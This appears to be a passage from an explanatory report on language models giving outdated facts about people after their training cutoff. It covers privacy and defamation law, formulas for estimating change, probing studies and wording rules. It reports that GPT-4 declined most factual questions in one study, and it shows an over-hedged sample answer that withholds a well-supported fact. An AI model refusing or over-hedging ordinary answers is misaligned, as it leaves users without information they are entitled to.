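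The GDPR protects only living people. Describing a dead person as alive therefore breaches no GDPR duty to that person, though national laws may add protection. But if a model's output describes a living person as dead, false data is being processed about someone who can complain.

The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the national regulators, addressed AI output in its draft *Guidelines 03/2026 on web scraping in the context of generative AI* (July 2026). If a company expects its model to produce personal data, the output should meet the accuracy requirement, as should the data the company collects. The data must be accurate and current for the purpose they serve. A history of a 2006 trial can report a conviction that no longer stands, but an assistant telling an employer about the defendant's record today cannot present that conviction as current.

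In its draft guidance, the EDPB also warns that scraped data can go out of date in storage. It recommends that companies choose official, maintained sources, check samples for factual accuracy and record when they scraped each item. The scraping date alone is of limited help because crawls also pick up neglected pages, so a company would also need to know when someone wrote or last checked each page. The guidance is not yet final, and the EDPB took comments on it until October 30, 2026.

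OpenAI has said that it cannot correct individual facts. In April 2024, noyb filed a complaint with the Austrian authority over a false date of birth. According to noyb's *ChatGPT provides false information about people, and OpenAI can't correct it* (2024), the company argued that factual accuracy "remains an area of active research". Correcting a single fact is technically difficult because a model's weights are not a database of separate facts. Even the EDPB draft states that companies cannot easily delete personal data from a trained model.

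In May 2024, a task force of European regulators concluded that warning users about possible errors helps them avoid misreading ChatGPT's answers but does not satisfy the accuracy principle, according to Reuters' *EU data protection board says ChatGPT still not meeting data accuracy standards* (2024). The task force also wrote that "technical impossibility cannot be invoked to justify non-compliance", as quoted in CoinGape's *EDPB Report Criticizes ChatGPT GDPR Compliance*.

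Where correction was not feasible, OpenAI suggested that people ask for erasure instead, according to a task force passage quoted in Global Relay's *EU taskforce reports on tackling ChatGPT privacy challenges*. Erasure can be a poor substitute when a fact is outdated. For example, a man whose conviction was quashed may want ChatGPT to report his acquittal, but erasing everything about the case under the "right to be forgotten" would remove the acquittal too.

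A third option is to correct the answer without changing the weights. The European Data Protection Supervisor, which oversees the EU's own institutions, gives an invented example in its guidance to them (EDPS, 2025). An employee complains that an institution's chatbot gives a false account of their career. The institution finds no error in its databases and says it can't correct an error whose source it can't find. The employee then sends the full conversation, including the prompts, which lets the institution reproduce the error. It accepts the request and gives the model an instruction that stops it from repeating the false account.

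The example does not bind private companies, and the same guidance warns that an institution may have to retrain a model if a correction affects the model itself. But the example suggests a practical procedure. A person who complains should save the whole conversation, and a company should have a form that accepts it. If the fact is outdated, the company also needs the date of the change and a document that proves it, because its training data will support the old version.

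The Irish regulator, the DPC (2026), closed a complaint as settled after OpenAI said it would filter the person's verified data out of future training runs. The company had searched its training data for the person's email address and found nothing. Newspaper articles rarely contain the email addresses of the people they describe, so such a search reveals little about what a model has learned about them. Filtering would also not change the model already in use.

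Enforcement has been slow. The Austrian authority passed the complaint about the date of birth to Ireland, where it was still pending in December 2025, according to noyb's *C078 OpenAI OpCo, LLC*. Italy's regulator fined OpenAI €15 million in 2024 for several violations involving ChatGPT, but a court in Rome annulled the decision in March 2026, according to Cross-Border Data Forum's *Generative AI and GDPR Enforcement in Europe*.

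In May 2026, four Canadian regulators concluded that OpenAI had broken federal and provincial privacy laws in developing and launching ChatGPT. Accuracy was one of seven issues they examined, according to PPC Land's *Canadian regulators find ChatGPT privacy rules broken from the start* (2026). Engadget's *Canadian officials claim OpenAI violated federal and provincial privacy laws* lists steps due within six months, including a better explanation of how users can challenge the accuracy of ChatGPT's answers.

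### Defamation and statements that used to be true

Defamation law protects reputation, so many outdated statements fall outside it. Saying that Olaf Scholz is still chancellor, for example, doesn't damage his reputation. Courts in England and the United States have also generally not treated a false report of someone's death as defamatory. If a model describes someone who has died as still alive, that person cannot sue.

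In both countries, liability for a statement that does damage a reputation, such as "she is in prison for theft", broadly depends on whether it was substantially true when the defendant published it. A newspaper that accurately reported this in 2008 did not defame her by leaving the article in its archive after her release. A chatbot that writes the same sentence in 2026 is making a new statement about the present, and its earlier truth should be no defense. A sentence in the past tense is harder to judge. "A court convicted her in 2006" remains literally true after a successful appeal, and whether it is defamatory depends on whether readers take it to mean that she is guilty. Courts have mostly faced this question over old news reports. In an English defamation case, a conviction is conclusive proof of guilt, but not once a court has quashed it.

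How any of this applies to an AI company is unsettled. Tedone thinks one of the hardest questions in the field is who, if anyone, counts as the publisher of a chatbot's answer. English law also requires serious harm to reputation, which she expects to be difficult to show when one user has read the answer and did not believe it. Serious harm would be easier to show for an outdated conviction, because the user is more likely to believe it. If that user is an employer, one reader may be enough for the person to lose a job.

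The Georgia court's reasoning might not apply to such a case either. Riehl knew that ChatGPT invented things and had reason to doubt what he read. A reader has less reason to doubt a true story that leaves out the ending, and would not learn from a general warning about errors that this particular conviction might no longer stand.

Fault may also be easier to prove when a company has been told of the error. The law professor Eric Goldman, in *ChatGPT Defeats Defamation Lawsuit Over Hallucination* (2025), reads the ruling as implying that a company which takes steps against hallucination cannot have acted with "actual malice", the standard for public figures, which means knowing that a statement is false or recklessly ignoring the possibility. But if a woman sends the company the judgment that quashed her conviction, and its chatbot still calls her a thief six months later, the company has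 had specific notice of the error, and its general precautions are a much weaker defense.

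## Estimating whether a fact has changed since the cutoff

Besides the harm an outdated fact could cause, a developer needs to estimate how likely the fact is to have changed, which depends mostly on the kind of fact. A date of birth stays the same, a country usually gets a new head of government every few years, and some football clubs change coaches every season.

Piryani, Mert and Jatowt (2026), in *How often do Answers Change?*, sorted 4,031 questions into twelve classes by how soon the answer is likely to change, from "within an hour" to "never". An open-weight model labeled each question 13 times, and the researchers took the most frequent class. Graduate students also labeled a sample of 240 questions, and their classes matched the model's for 76% of them. For 28% of the full set, the class depended on circumstances. For example, the leader of the Olympic medal table can change every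 hour during the Games but not between them. Similarly, a minister whose government has just lost its majority is more likely to be out of office in six months than one in a stable government.

### The constant-rate formula

The simplest estimate assumes that a fact is equally likely to change in every month. Let ρ be the change rate, meaning the average number of changes per year, and let t be the number of years since the model's knowledge of the fact ended. Then

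chance of change = 1 − exp(−ρt)

If we divide t into n short periods, the chance of no change in a given period is about 1 − ρt/n. The chance of no change over all of t is then about (1 − ρt/n)ⁿ, which approaches exp(−ρt) as the periods get shorter. For a post, ρ is one divided by the average time that people hold it.

| Average time in the post | ρ | Chance of change after 6 months | After 18 months |
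|---|---|---|---|
| 4 years | 0.25 | 12% | 31% |
| 18 months | 0.67 | 28% | 63% |

When the time since the cutoff equals the average tenure in a post, there is still a 37% chance that nobody new has taken over.

Wikidata's dated histories supply ρ for many public posts. A club that has changed its coach four times in six years has a rate of 0.67. A post with no recorded change would have a rate of zero, and the formula would then rule out any change forever. The usual repair is to mix the post's own record with the average for posts of its kind. With k changes in T years and an average rate r for similar posts, one simple version is

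ρ = (k + 1) / (T + 1/r)

Suppose a hospital has had the same director for the five years on record, and similar hospitals change directors every five years on average, so r = 0.2 per year. Then ρ = 1/(5 + 5) = 0.1 per year, and the chance of a new director after 18 months is 14%. The average for similar hospitals has less effect on the estimate when the record is longer.

The other input, t, should be the time since the effective cutoff, which for Gemini 3.8 Flash can be January 2025 instead of March 2026. If people hold a post for four years on average, the chance that its holder has changed by December 2026 is 17% counting from March 2026 and 38% counting from January 2025.

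Software should also supply today's date, because a model's own estimate of it is unreliable. *Do Language Models Consistently Encode the Current Year?* tested models on 18 recurring facts, such as the host city of the most recent Summer Olympics. The answers were not consistent with any single year. Base models gave answers that were once correct but already outdated at the training cutoff to 81% of the prompts, and answers that were current at the cutoff to only 4%.

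When one sentence contains several facts, their rates of change add up. In a sample that *Temporal Validity Change Prediction* (2024) examined, a third of the statements contained at least two pieces of information that stop being true at different times. For example, a sentence might give a woman's job, her husband's job and her son's football club, each with a rate of 0.25 a year. If the three change independently, the chance that at least one is out of date after six months is 31%, compared with 12% for each fact alone.

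This section covers only changes after the cutoff, not the competition between old and new names in a model's weights, which *Right Knowledge, Wrong Answer* describes.

### Where the rate is not constant

Elections can make the formula's estimate too low or too high. In February 2025, a model with a cutoff of October 2024 would have been four months behind, and a rate of 0.25 per year would have put the chance of a new US president at 8%. The real chance was 100%, since Joe Biden was not running again. In December 2026, the same formula gives a model with a cutoff of March 2025 a 35% chance that the president has changed, although no presidential term ended in between.

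A better estimate separates the scheduled change from the unscheduled ones. If one election falls between the cutoff and today, e is the chance that it brings in someone new, and ρ₀ is the rate of resignations, deaths and other surprises, then

chance of change = 1 − (1 − e) × exp(−ρ₀t)

With the illustrative values e = 0.4, ρ₀ = 0.05 and t = 1.5, this gives 44%. The training text often helps in estimating e. By January 2025, German newspapers had printed the date of the February election many times, along with polls that showed Olaf Scholz's party far behind. This coverage gave a model trained on it good evidence that "Scholz is chancellor" would soon be false.

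The formula also ignores how long a fact has already been true. Karhade (2026), in *Not All Memories Age the Same*, fitted a more flexible curve, the Weibull distribution, to how long values last before a different one replaces them. If a fact is already a years old at the cutoff, the chance that it changes in the next t years is

1 − exp[(a/τ)^κ − ((a + t)/τ)^κ]

The scale τ sets how long such facts typically last. When the shape κ is 1, a fact's age doesn't affect its chance of changing, and the formula reduces to the constant-rate one with ρ = 1/τ. When κ is below 1, a fact is less likely to change the longer it has been true. For example, with τ = 4 years and κ = 0.7, the chance of leaving a post over the next six months is 21% for someone who has just taken it and 6% for someone ten years into it. The constant-rate formula gives 12% for both.

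Karhade found κ below 1 in every group of facts from 107 Wikipedia articles and in nine of ten groups from simulated patient records. The exception was chemotherapy drugs, which doctors replace after a planned course. Posts with fixed terms probably behave more like the chemotherapy drugs than like the other groups. κ may be below 1 partly because some groups mix facts that change quickly with facts that change slowly. The facts that last ten years are then mostly the slow ones, even if each fact has a constant rate of change.

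In the same study, ranking all facts by the same rate of aging worked 18 times worse than ignoring age. A developer with only one rate for job titles, birthplaces and convictions is therefore probably better off ignoring age too.

Some changes also happen to many people at once. The British act of May 2024 quashed hundreds of convictions on the same day, which an average rate of overturned convictions calculated from earlier years would not have predicted.

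### A death example

The chance that someone has died depends mostly on age. The Social Security Administration's *Actuarial Life Table*, based on US deaths in 2023, lists the probability of dying within a year for each age and sex.

George Foreman turned 76 in January 2025, the month Gemini 2.5 Flash's training text ends. Suppose someone asks the model about him eighteen months later. According to the table, a 76-year-old man has a 3.7% chance of dying within a year, so 96.3% survive it. At 77 the chance is 4.1% a year, or about 2.1% for half a year, so 97.9% of the survivors live through the next six months. Multiplying the two survival rates gives 94.3%, so the chance of death over the eighteen months is 5.7%.

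| Age at the cutoff | Chance that a man dies within 18 months | Chance that a woman does |
|---|---|---|
| 40 | 0.5% | 0.3% |
| 60 | 1.7% | 1.1% |
| 76 | 5.7% | 4.1% |
| 90 | 23% | 19% |

A constant rate based on men's life expectancy at birth, about 76 years, would give 2% for every man in the table. That is four times the right figure at age 40 and less than a tenth of it at 90.

The table describes the whole US population, so the chance of death is much higher for an actor known to be seriously ill and probably lower for a wealthy one. The user's question is also evidence, because people look someone up more often after a death. If users were five times as likely to ask what happened to Foreman after his death as before it (a figure invented for illustration), the odds that he has died would rise from 0.060 to 0.30, and the probability from 5.7% to 23%. At 23%, writing that he "is alive"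 would be careless, but the chance is far too low to report that he has died.

### Predicting how long a fact stays true

Life tables and Wikidata cover only some facts. For the others, a model can try to use a fact's wording to predict how long it will stay true. Zhang and Choi (2023) introduced this task as fact duration prediction in *Mitigating Temporal Misalignment by Discarding Outdated Facts*.

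In one method, researchers turned each question and its answer into a statement and added the word "lasting" and two blanks, one for a number and one for a unit. BERT, a small language model built to fill in blanks, then gave a probability to each of 13 durations, from seconds to centuries. Most of its useful training examples came from Wikidata. One was a businessman who lived in Oshawa, Ontario, from 1856 to 1878, a duration of 22 years.

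Zhang and Choi's system predicted how long facts would stay true, and it came within three years of the correct duration for 65% of 322 questions that people had typed into a search engine. Always predicting the average duration came that close for only 11%.

They used the predictions to correct the confidence of two older question-answering systems, which had learned answers from 2018 and now faced questions about 2021. If c is a system's confidence in an answer and m is the gap of three years, then

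adjusted confidence = c × P(the fact lasts at least m years)

If a system is 80% confident in an answer that has a 60% chance of lasting three years, multiplying the two would lower its confidence to 48% after three years. This adjustment roughly halved the average gap between confidence and accuracy, from 0.265 to 0.131 for one system and from 0.433 to 0.235 for the other.

Most of the improvement, though, came from lowering confidence overall rather than adjusting it for individual facts. When Zhang and Choi instead lowered confidence by the same amount for every question, the gaps fell to 0.180 and 0.259. The systems had been too confident about everything, so any reduction helped. The adjusted scores were also barely better than the originals at separating right answers from wrong ones.

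Zhang and Choi acknowledge that their method ignores when a fact began. It compares the fact's predicted duration with the time since training, so it would treat a chancellor with a four-year term as still in office for four years after the cutoff, even if three years of the term had passed before the cutoff.

Zhang and Choi also tested GPT-4, which declined to answer 86% of the questions, including 79% of those whose answers had not changed between 2018 and 2021. They concluded that GPT-4 declines too often. I think this is too harsh, because they counted any answer that mentioned the cutoff as a refusal, even if it named someone. Their split also does not show which facts had changed since GPT-4's cutoff of September 2021, because almost all of the period from 2018 to 2021 came before that cutoff.

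Later researchers mostly simplified the task to a yes-or-no question about whether an answer can change. For *Will It Still Be True Tomorrow?* (2025), Pletenev, Marina and colleagues collected 4,757 questions, most from users of a chat assistant, and trained a small classifier on them in seven languages. It scored 0.91 on a measure where 1 is perfect and guessing scores 0.64. The best of the 12 language models they tested scored 0.88, and GPT-4.1 scored 0.81.

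The classifier sometimes mistakenly treated facts about living people as fixed, such as the films Simu Liu has acted in or the number of books Stephen King has written. Pletenev and colleagues point out that questions about these facts would have permanent answers if the person were dead, so classifying them correctly requires knowing whether the person is alive.

*Chronocept* (2025) describes a statement's validity as a probability curve over time, which can be lopsided, instead of a single expiry date. *Risk-Constrained Freshness-Aware Semantic Caching for Open-Web Retrieval-Augmented LLMs* (2026) uses the constant-rate formula to decide when a stored web answer is too old to reuse. It expresses the rate as a half-life h, the time after which the chance of change reaches 50%, so that ρ = ln 2 / h. The half-life is three hours for live scores, 16 days for facts about companies, and 22 days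 for historical facts and definitions. The last figure must reflect how often people edit web pages, because the facts themselves rarely change. By the same formula, a post that people hold for four years on average has a half-life of 2.8 years.

### Why the model's confidence is a poor guide

An event after the cutoff cannot lower the probability a model gives to an outdated answer if nobody has updated its weights since. When asked who the German chancellor is, Gemini 2.5 Flash gives "Scholz" the same probability the day before Merz's election as it does a year after. That probability reflects how consistently the training text supported the name, and for a chancellor of three years the support was overwhelming.

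Entropy, −Σ p ln p, is a common measure of confidence, where p is the probability the model gives each possible next word. It is low when one word gets nearly all the probability. Elbadry and colleagues measured entropy when six models named someone who had already left a post before the cutoff. A filter set to catch unusually high entropy missed 55% of these outdated answers. In 31% of the outdated answers, the model was more confident than in a typical correct answer.

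Fierro, Garneau and colleagues (2024) found in *MuLan* that models' confidence differs between facts that can change and facts that cannot. Pletenev and colleagues found correlations between 0.17 and 0.35 for this link, too weak to rely on. Even a perfect correlation would only show that an answer can change, and a developer needs to know whether it has.

Asking a model whether it knows a fact works no better. *LLMs Don't Know What They Know* (Qian, Wang and colleagues, 2026) used 2,226 dated facts about the US economy, such as monthly inflation and share prices. GPT-5 picked the right value for 76% of the facts that could not be guessed from the previous month. When each value came with the options "I know this value" and "I do not know this value", it chose a "know" option for only 38% of these facts. It was right on 61% of the facts it marked as unknown, compared with about 27% for guessing.

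Llama 3.3 70B, an open-weight model from Meta, kept choosing "I know this value" for facts up to early 2023, although its accuracy fell to chance after mid-2021, two and a half years before its stated cutoff. This overconfidence is the more dangerous error for outdated facts. The boundary may be later for facts about people, because a model probably retains the name of a prime minister better than a share price on a particular day. Still, a model's claim to know something is weak evidence about where its knowledge ends.

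### The drift-probe study

Elbadry and colleagues looked for a better signal inside the models. They asked 3,511 questions about 1,342 facts of four kinds: heads of government, head coaches, chairs of organizations and owners of companies. For each fact, they used Wikidata's dated list of everyone who had held the position. They counted a fact as changed if the holder at a model's cutoff differed from the holder in April 2026, and they sorted the answers into five main categories. The examples and counts here are for Llama 2, whose cutoff is September 2022.

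| Changed since the cutoff? | Who the answer names | Example | Answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| no | the correct holder | Mark Carney at the Bank of England in 2014 | 279 |
| no | someone who had left before the cutoff | Toshiba as owner of Dynabook in 2020 (correct: Sharp) | 130 |
| yes | someone who had left before the cutoff | Thomas Tuchel as coach of Paris Saint-Germain in 2026 (correct: Luis Enrique) | 190 |
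| yes | the holder at the cutoff | Tom Wolf as governor of Pennsylvania in 2024 (correct: Josh Shapiro) | 165 |
| yes | nobody on the list | Bilić as coach of the Croatian club NK Lokomotiva in 2026 (correct: Jelavić) | 864 |

For changed facts, Llama 2 named someone who was not on Wikidata's list of holders far more often than it gave an outdated name. Gemma 2 9B, a newer model from Google, did both about equally often (135 unlisted names and 127 outdated ones). Some of the unlisted names, which were counted as made up, may be real holders missing from Wikidata.

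While a model processes text, each of its layers turns the text so far into a hidden state, a list of a few thousand numbers. A linear probe multiplies each number by a weight and adds up the results to produce a score. Researchers set the weights using examples with known labels. Because a probe is so simple, it can only succeed if the information is already present in the hidden state in an accessible form. Elbadry and colleagues trained a probe for each model to predict whether a fact had changed since the cutoff, using 80% of the facts for training and the rest for testing.

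The results are reported as AUROC, which is the probability that the probe gives a higher score to a randomly chosen question whose answer has changed than to a randomly chosen question whose answer has not. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect.

Across the six models, the probe scored between 0.80 and 0.93. Eleven other methods, which rely on confidence, correctness or consistency, averaged between 0.49 and 0.56. The constant-rate formula, which estimates each fact's rate of change from its history before the cutoff, scored 0.709 without using the model's internals. It works only for facts that had already changed at least once, which made up 92% of the questions. The probe scored 0.905 on those questions.

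A hidden state cannot contain an event that nobody had written about yet, so my best guess is that the probe picks up signs in the training text that a change was coming or overdue, such as a coach on a losing run or an owner looking for a buyer. Two results fit this. The probe scored 0.777 on facts with no earlier change, so it uses more than the history of turnover. It also did better on facts that often appear near dates in a large sample of training text (0.945 for the top quarter) than on those that rarely do (0.782 for the bottom quarter).

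To help rule out simpler explanations, the researchers tested only on years after each model's cutoff, since a question about 2026 is more likely to concern a changed fact than one about 2015. Without this restriction, the scores were 0.94 to 0.98. They also gave pairs of models with different cutoffs the same questions about positions that had changed hands between the two dates. The model with the earlier cutoff got the higher score in at least 97.5% of cases. Each model had its own probe, trained on labels that followed that model's cutoff, so some of this difference may come from how the probes were trained.

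The probe's score was almost unrelated to the models' correctness and uncertainty. Removing information about both from the hidden states changed the probe's AUROC by at most 0.002. A separate probe distinguished the names of former holders from made-up names with an AUROC of 0.89 to 0.99.

To see how much this would help, Elbadry and colleagues simulated a system that can look up only 20% of its answers. They used each method to choose which answers to check.

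| Method for choosing the 20% | Outdated facts caught |
|---|---|
| random choice | 20% |
| probe trained on correctness | 29% |
| entropy of the answer's first word | 45% |
| constant-rate formula | 49% |
| drift probe | 63% |

Entropy does surprisingly well for a method with an AUROC near 0.5, probably because the count includes changed facts for which the model made up a name, and made-up names tend to have high entropy. Another simulation counted only answers that named a real past or present holder. In that simulation, the drift probe caught 66% and no confidence method caught more than 34%.

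The overall benefit was smaller. With 20% of the answers checked, 76.5% of all answers were correct when the drift probe was used to choose which ones to check, compared with 73.0% for entropy and 71.7% for random choice. Every simulated lookup returned the right answer, so a real search engine would do worse.

The six models have between 2 and 9 billion weights, and the latest cutoff is June 2024. It is unknown whether the signal exists in today's much larger commercial models. Facts about most private people would fall in the bottom quarter, where the probe was weakest. A wider version of the test covered 18 kinds of fact, but none was about deaths, changed names or court cases. The probe averaged 0.82 when tested on a kind of fact it had not seen in training.

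Training the probe also requires many examples of facts that have changed since the model's cutoff, and few exist for a newly released model. The company would have to wait for more facts to change, or train the probe on changes from shortly before the cutoff, which would make it less accurate.

### What a developer can use without the weights

Most developers reach a model through a company's servers and cannot see its hidden states. For them, the constant-rate formula is the best-tested option. It caught 49% of outdated facts in the simulation, against 63% for the probe, and it needs only public dates and a calendar. Several additions are cheap:

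- For offices with fixed terms, a list of election dates and term ends matters more than the rate.
- For people with a known birth date, a life table gives the chance of death.
- For everything else, a classifier such as the one by Pletenev and colleagues can flag questions whose answers can change. It should treat every fact about a living person as changeable unless there is a good reason not to.

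Commercial assistants may already consider whether an answer could change when deciding to search the web. Pletenev and colleagues recorded whether GPT-4o searched the web for each of 400 questions. Its searches correlated more strongly with whether the answer could change (at least 0.66) than with any measure of uncertainty (at most 0.36).

Nobody seems to have published change rates for convictions or names, so developers may have to guess them. Even an unlikely change can matter if the resulting error would be harmful enough. Suppose there is a 0.5% chance that a court has overturned a particular conviction since the cutoff, and a 31% chance that a company has a new chief executive. If repeating the overturned conviction to an employer does a thousand times as much harm as naming the wrong executive, the expected harm is about 16 times higher for the conviction, even though it is 62 times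 less likely to have changed.

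## Answering from memory when no search is possible

A model must answer from its weights when it runs offline, when the developer has not connected a search tool, or when a search fails. It then cannot learn what happened after its cutoff. The developer can still get the model to give the latest fact in its weights, take today's date into account, and tell the reader how old the information is.

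### Getting the newest name out of the weights

A model can prefer an outdated name even when its weights contain the new one, as Hossain and colleagues found in *Right Knowledge, Wrong Answer*. They tested four base models on 8,746 changes of head of state, head of government, chief executive, organization chair and head coach between 2010 and 2024.

For each change, the researchers asked the model one question without a date, such as "Who is the head coach of Paris Saint-Germain?", and one with a date from the new holder's term, such as "As of 2024, who was the head coach of Paris Saint-Germain?". They counted a change as a conflict if the old name scored higher on the undated question and the new name scored higher on the dated one. The new name also had to score at least −3 on the dated question, which corresponds to an average probability of about 5% per token. Below that, they assumed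 the model had not learned the new name.

They then tried two additions to the undated question, a short date in front ("In 2024:") and an instruction to answer with the most up-to-date fact.

| Model | Conflicts among recoverable facts | Conflicts a date resolved | Conflicts the instruction resolved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 4.1% | 61% | 42% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 7.1% | 78% | 28% |
| Mistral 7B | 8.5% | 79% | 15% |
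| Llama 3.1 8B | 10.3% | 81% | 19% |

Heads of state had the highest conflict rates, between 7% and 24% depending on the model. The instruction did worse than the date, probably because the word "current" appears in texts from every year, while "2024" appears mostly in texts that reflect who held the post in 2024.

Adding a date worked partly because Hossain and colleagues had selected conflicts in which a dated question brought out the new name, so a second dated question was likely to do the same. These conflicts are also a small part of the problem. Across all 8,746 changes, every model scored the old name higher on the undated question in 53% to 54% of cases, and only 2% to 13% of those cases were conflicts. In the rest, the model had not learned the new name well enough or adding the date did not raise the new name's score above the old one's.

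When the researchers let the models write freely instead of scoring two given names, the output was often a definition or other text without a name, and no method reliably produced the new holder's name. Base models are prone to leaving out the name, while an assistant would normally give one.

To find out where the preference arises, the researchers copied the hidden state at the last token of the dated question into the undated question, one layer at a time. At the most effective layer, this switched the answer in 72% to 85% of conflicts. They also computed the average difference that a date makes to the hidden state and added it to undated questions, which switched 29% to 62% of the answers. A random change of the same size switched 18% to 31%, so the direction of the change matters, but some preferences for the old name must be slight. Neither method is a practical remedy, since both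 need access to the model's internals and adding a date to the question works better.

Ideally, a developer would add the date only to questions with two competing names. Hossain and colleagues trained a linear probe to find these questions, but it failed. When no country, company or club appeared in both the training and test questions, its AUROC was 0.47 to 0.66, close to chance. At the main threshold, it found 3% to 23% of the questions with competing names.

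The drift probe of Elbadry and colleagues, which scored 0.80 to 0.93, predicts whether a fact has changed since the cutoff. The conflict detector looks for a change before the cutoff that the model has learned but ranks second. For a model whose training text ends in January 2025, a question about the German chancellor in June 2025 should set off the drift probe but not the conflict detector, because the weights do not contain Merz as chancellor. If the training text ends in June 2025, the same question should set off only the conflict detector.

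A list of problem questions written for one model would not help much with another. Of the 1,287 changes that caused a conflict in at least one of the four models, only six did so in all four.

That leaves adding a date to every question, which has a drawback. The date changed the answers to 2% to 7% of control questions, where no conflict existed. For Llama 3.1 8B, a date on every question would correct about 8 of every 100 recoverable facts. If every changed control answer became wrong, it would also make 2 to 6 of every 100 control answers wrong. For the smallest Qwen model, it would correct between 2 and 3 and could make up to 7 wrong. Phan and Nguyen saw the same side effect when a date led two Chinese models to misplace Vietnamese wards that had not changed. Developers should therefore test the date on unchanged facts before adding it to every question.

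The developer also has to pick the date and, unlike Hossain and colleagues, does not know when each new holder took office. A date shortly before the effective cutoff is the natural choice, because the question is then about the latest state of affairs that the training text describes. For Gemini 2.5 Flash, that would be "As of December 2024". Today's date is instead useful for working out how old the answer is.

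### Reckoning from today's date

Developers usually put today's date in the system prompt. *Do Language Models Consistently Encode the Current Year?* shows that this changes which year a model outputs but hardly changes its verb tenses.

Stanford researchers gave models sentence openings such as "In 1960 there" and looked at the probabilities of the next word. Given 1960, a model continues with "was", and given a year far in the future, with "will" or "is". The first year for which present and future forms are together more probable than past forms counts as the model's present. In 13 base models, this year was on average within about ten months of the training cutoff. The perplexity method of Cheng, Marone and colleagues was off by 2.7 years on the same models, so verb tenses may also be a good way to find a cutoff that a company has not published.

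Then the researchers put "The current year is" and a year into the system prompt, for each year from 1900 to 2250. They counted how often the model named that year when asked, and how often its verb tenses matched that year.

| Model | Named the stated year | Tenses matched the stated year |
|---|---|---|
| OLMo 2 1B, trained with such a line | 94.6% | 1.7% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 30% | 26% |
| Qwen 3.5 9B | 100% | 1% |
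| Qwen 3.5 27B | 100% | 53% |

Whatever year the prompt gave, the small OLMo model used verb tenses that placed the present between 2019 and 2030. Most of the 351 years in the study are useless to a developer, who needs a shift of only one or two years. The study is good evidence that the two senses of the date are separate, but it does not measure how badly tenses lag over a gap of eighteen months. It also includes no model with more than 27 billion weights.

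The tenses a model uses and the year it names when asked come from different phases of training. The tenses come from the huge number of dated sentences in the training text. The named year settles only in the second phase, when the model trains on sample conversations. Before that phase, the small OLMo model's answers varied by about 15 years depending on how the question was worded, and afterwards they agreed. Editing the weights could change either the tenses or the named year, but no edit changed both.

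Telling a model the current date is likely to produce self-contradictory answers about people. A model told that today is July 1, 2026 may correctly give the year and then write that the German election "will take place" in February 2025. The date can also produce new errors. George Foreman was born in January 1949, so a model with the right date but no record of his death can work out that he "is 77". That was never true, because he died at 76.

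A developer can reduce the risk by telling the model what follows from the date as well as the date itself. The instruction could give today's date and the effective cutoff, then ask the model to work out the gap, recall any election or end of term that falls in it, and put everything it remembers about living people in the past tense with a date. The Stanford study did not test this, so it is worth checking on a few dozen known changes first. Phan and Nguyen's results suggest repeating the date next to the question, where it had much more effect than in the system prompt.

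The cutoff date in the system prompt also has to be correct. In a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, *gpt-5.4 system prompt contains invalid cutoff of 2024-06*, a user reports that GPT-5.4 cited a cutoff of June 2024 from its system prompt and would not reliably state later facts. Another user got news up to June 2025 from the same model without a search. If both are right, the wrong date kept the model from reliably using a year of its knowledge.

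### Published rules for wording

Anthropic publishes the system prompt of its Claude apps. The version in Anthropic's *System-Prompts für Claude Fable 5.1* (2026), dated September 1, has a paragraph on the knowledge cutoff near its end. The model is to answer as a well-informed person from June 2026 would when talking to someone from today, and the app fills in today's date. The paragraph then sets out what to do in particular cases:

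- For current news and office holders, give the latest information from before the cutoff, note that it may be outdated, and point to web search.
- For events that may have happened after the cutoff, say that the model often cannot know either way.
- Neither confirm nor deny a claim about a later event that the model cannot check.
- If there is no real basis for a name or figure, say so instead of guessing.
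- Mention the cutoff only when it is relevant.

Together these rules cover both outdated and invented names. The comparison with a well-informed person is useful because people handle this situation every day. Someone back from six months at a research station would still name the chancellor they remember, but would not argue if a friend mentioned a new one.

One sentence in the prompt is in tension with the rest. It instructs the model to point out wherever its knowledge "could be superseded" and to direct the person to web search. Almost any fact about a living person could be superseded, so a model that followed this literally would attach a warning to every biography. Another part of the prompt calls for brief caveats, so the warnings would at least be short.

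The prompt applies to Anthropic's own apps. A company that builds a product on the same model has to write its own rules, and these lines are a reasonable place to start.

OpenAI takes a more general approach, training its models on the Model Spec, a public description of how they should behave. Under the October 2026 version, models should be truthful about what they know, what they do and what they are uncertain about, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026). OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains that models need good judgment in situations their instructions do not address. An August update had already added a section called "Be clear about capabilities and limits" and clarified how to handle false or unsupported premises, according to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* (2026). In *OpenAI Updates Its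 Model Spec* (2026), the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz compared the October text with its predecessor and found the two similar in practice.

An earlier version of OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) is more direct about people. It gives "sharing inaccurate and potentially damaging information about a person" as an example of an error in carrying out a task, and lists expressing uncertainty as one way to reduce the impact of such errors.

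A general value covers situations that nobody thought to list, but a specific rule is easier to test. A tester can check whether an answer about an office holder contains a name, a date and a place to look. A developer who has to show that a model behaved well when asked about a particular person will find a specific rule like Anthropic's more useful.

### One answer in three versions

Suppose that in June 2025 someone asks a model whose text ends in January 2025 who the German chancellor is, and search is off.

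| Version | Answer |
|---|---|
| Bare | Olaf Scholz is the chancellor of Germany. |
| Over-hedged | As an AI, I do not have access to real-time information and may make mistakes. Political offices can change at any time. It is possible that Olaf Scholz is the chancellor, but I cannot confirm this. Please consult official sources. |
| Well hedged | Olaf Scholz was chancellor in January 2025, when my information ends. An election was due on February 23 and his party was far behind in the polls, so someone else may well hold the office by now. The German government's website has the current name. |

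The over-hedged answer gives no date, so the reader cannot tell whether the information is a week or three years old. It also casts doubt on whether Scholz was chancellor in January, which the model has every reason to state firmly. The well-hedged answer is definite about the past and uses the election coverage in the training text to give the reader a reason to expect a change.

For a post with no upcoming election, one clause is enough to date the answer, such as "As of January 2025, the director was ...". Any source suggested at the end has to be one likely to name the current holder. "Check recent news" helps with a chancellor but is useless for the director of a small hospital, whose name is more likely to be on the hospital's website.

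Verb tense needs more care when the person may have died. If someone asks what George Foreman is doing these days, the present tense in "Foreman lives in Texas, as of January 2025" still implies that he is alive. "Foreman was living in Texas as of January 2025" avoids this without suggesting that he has died.

### Denying a true report

A reader who gets an outdated name from a model can correct it from a current newspaper, but is worse off if the model then contradicts the newspaper.

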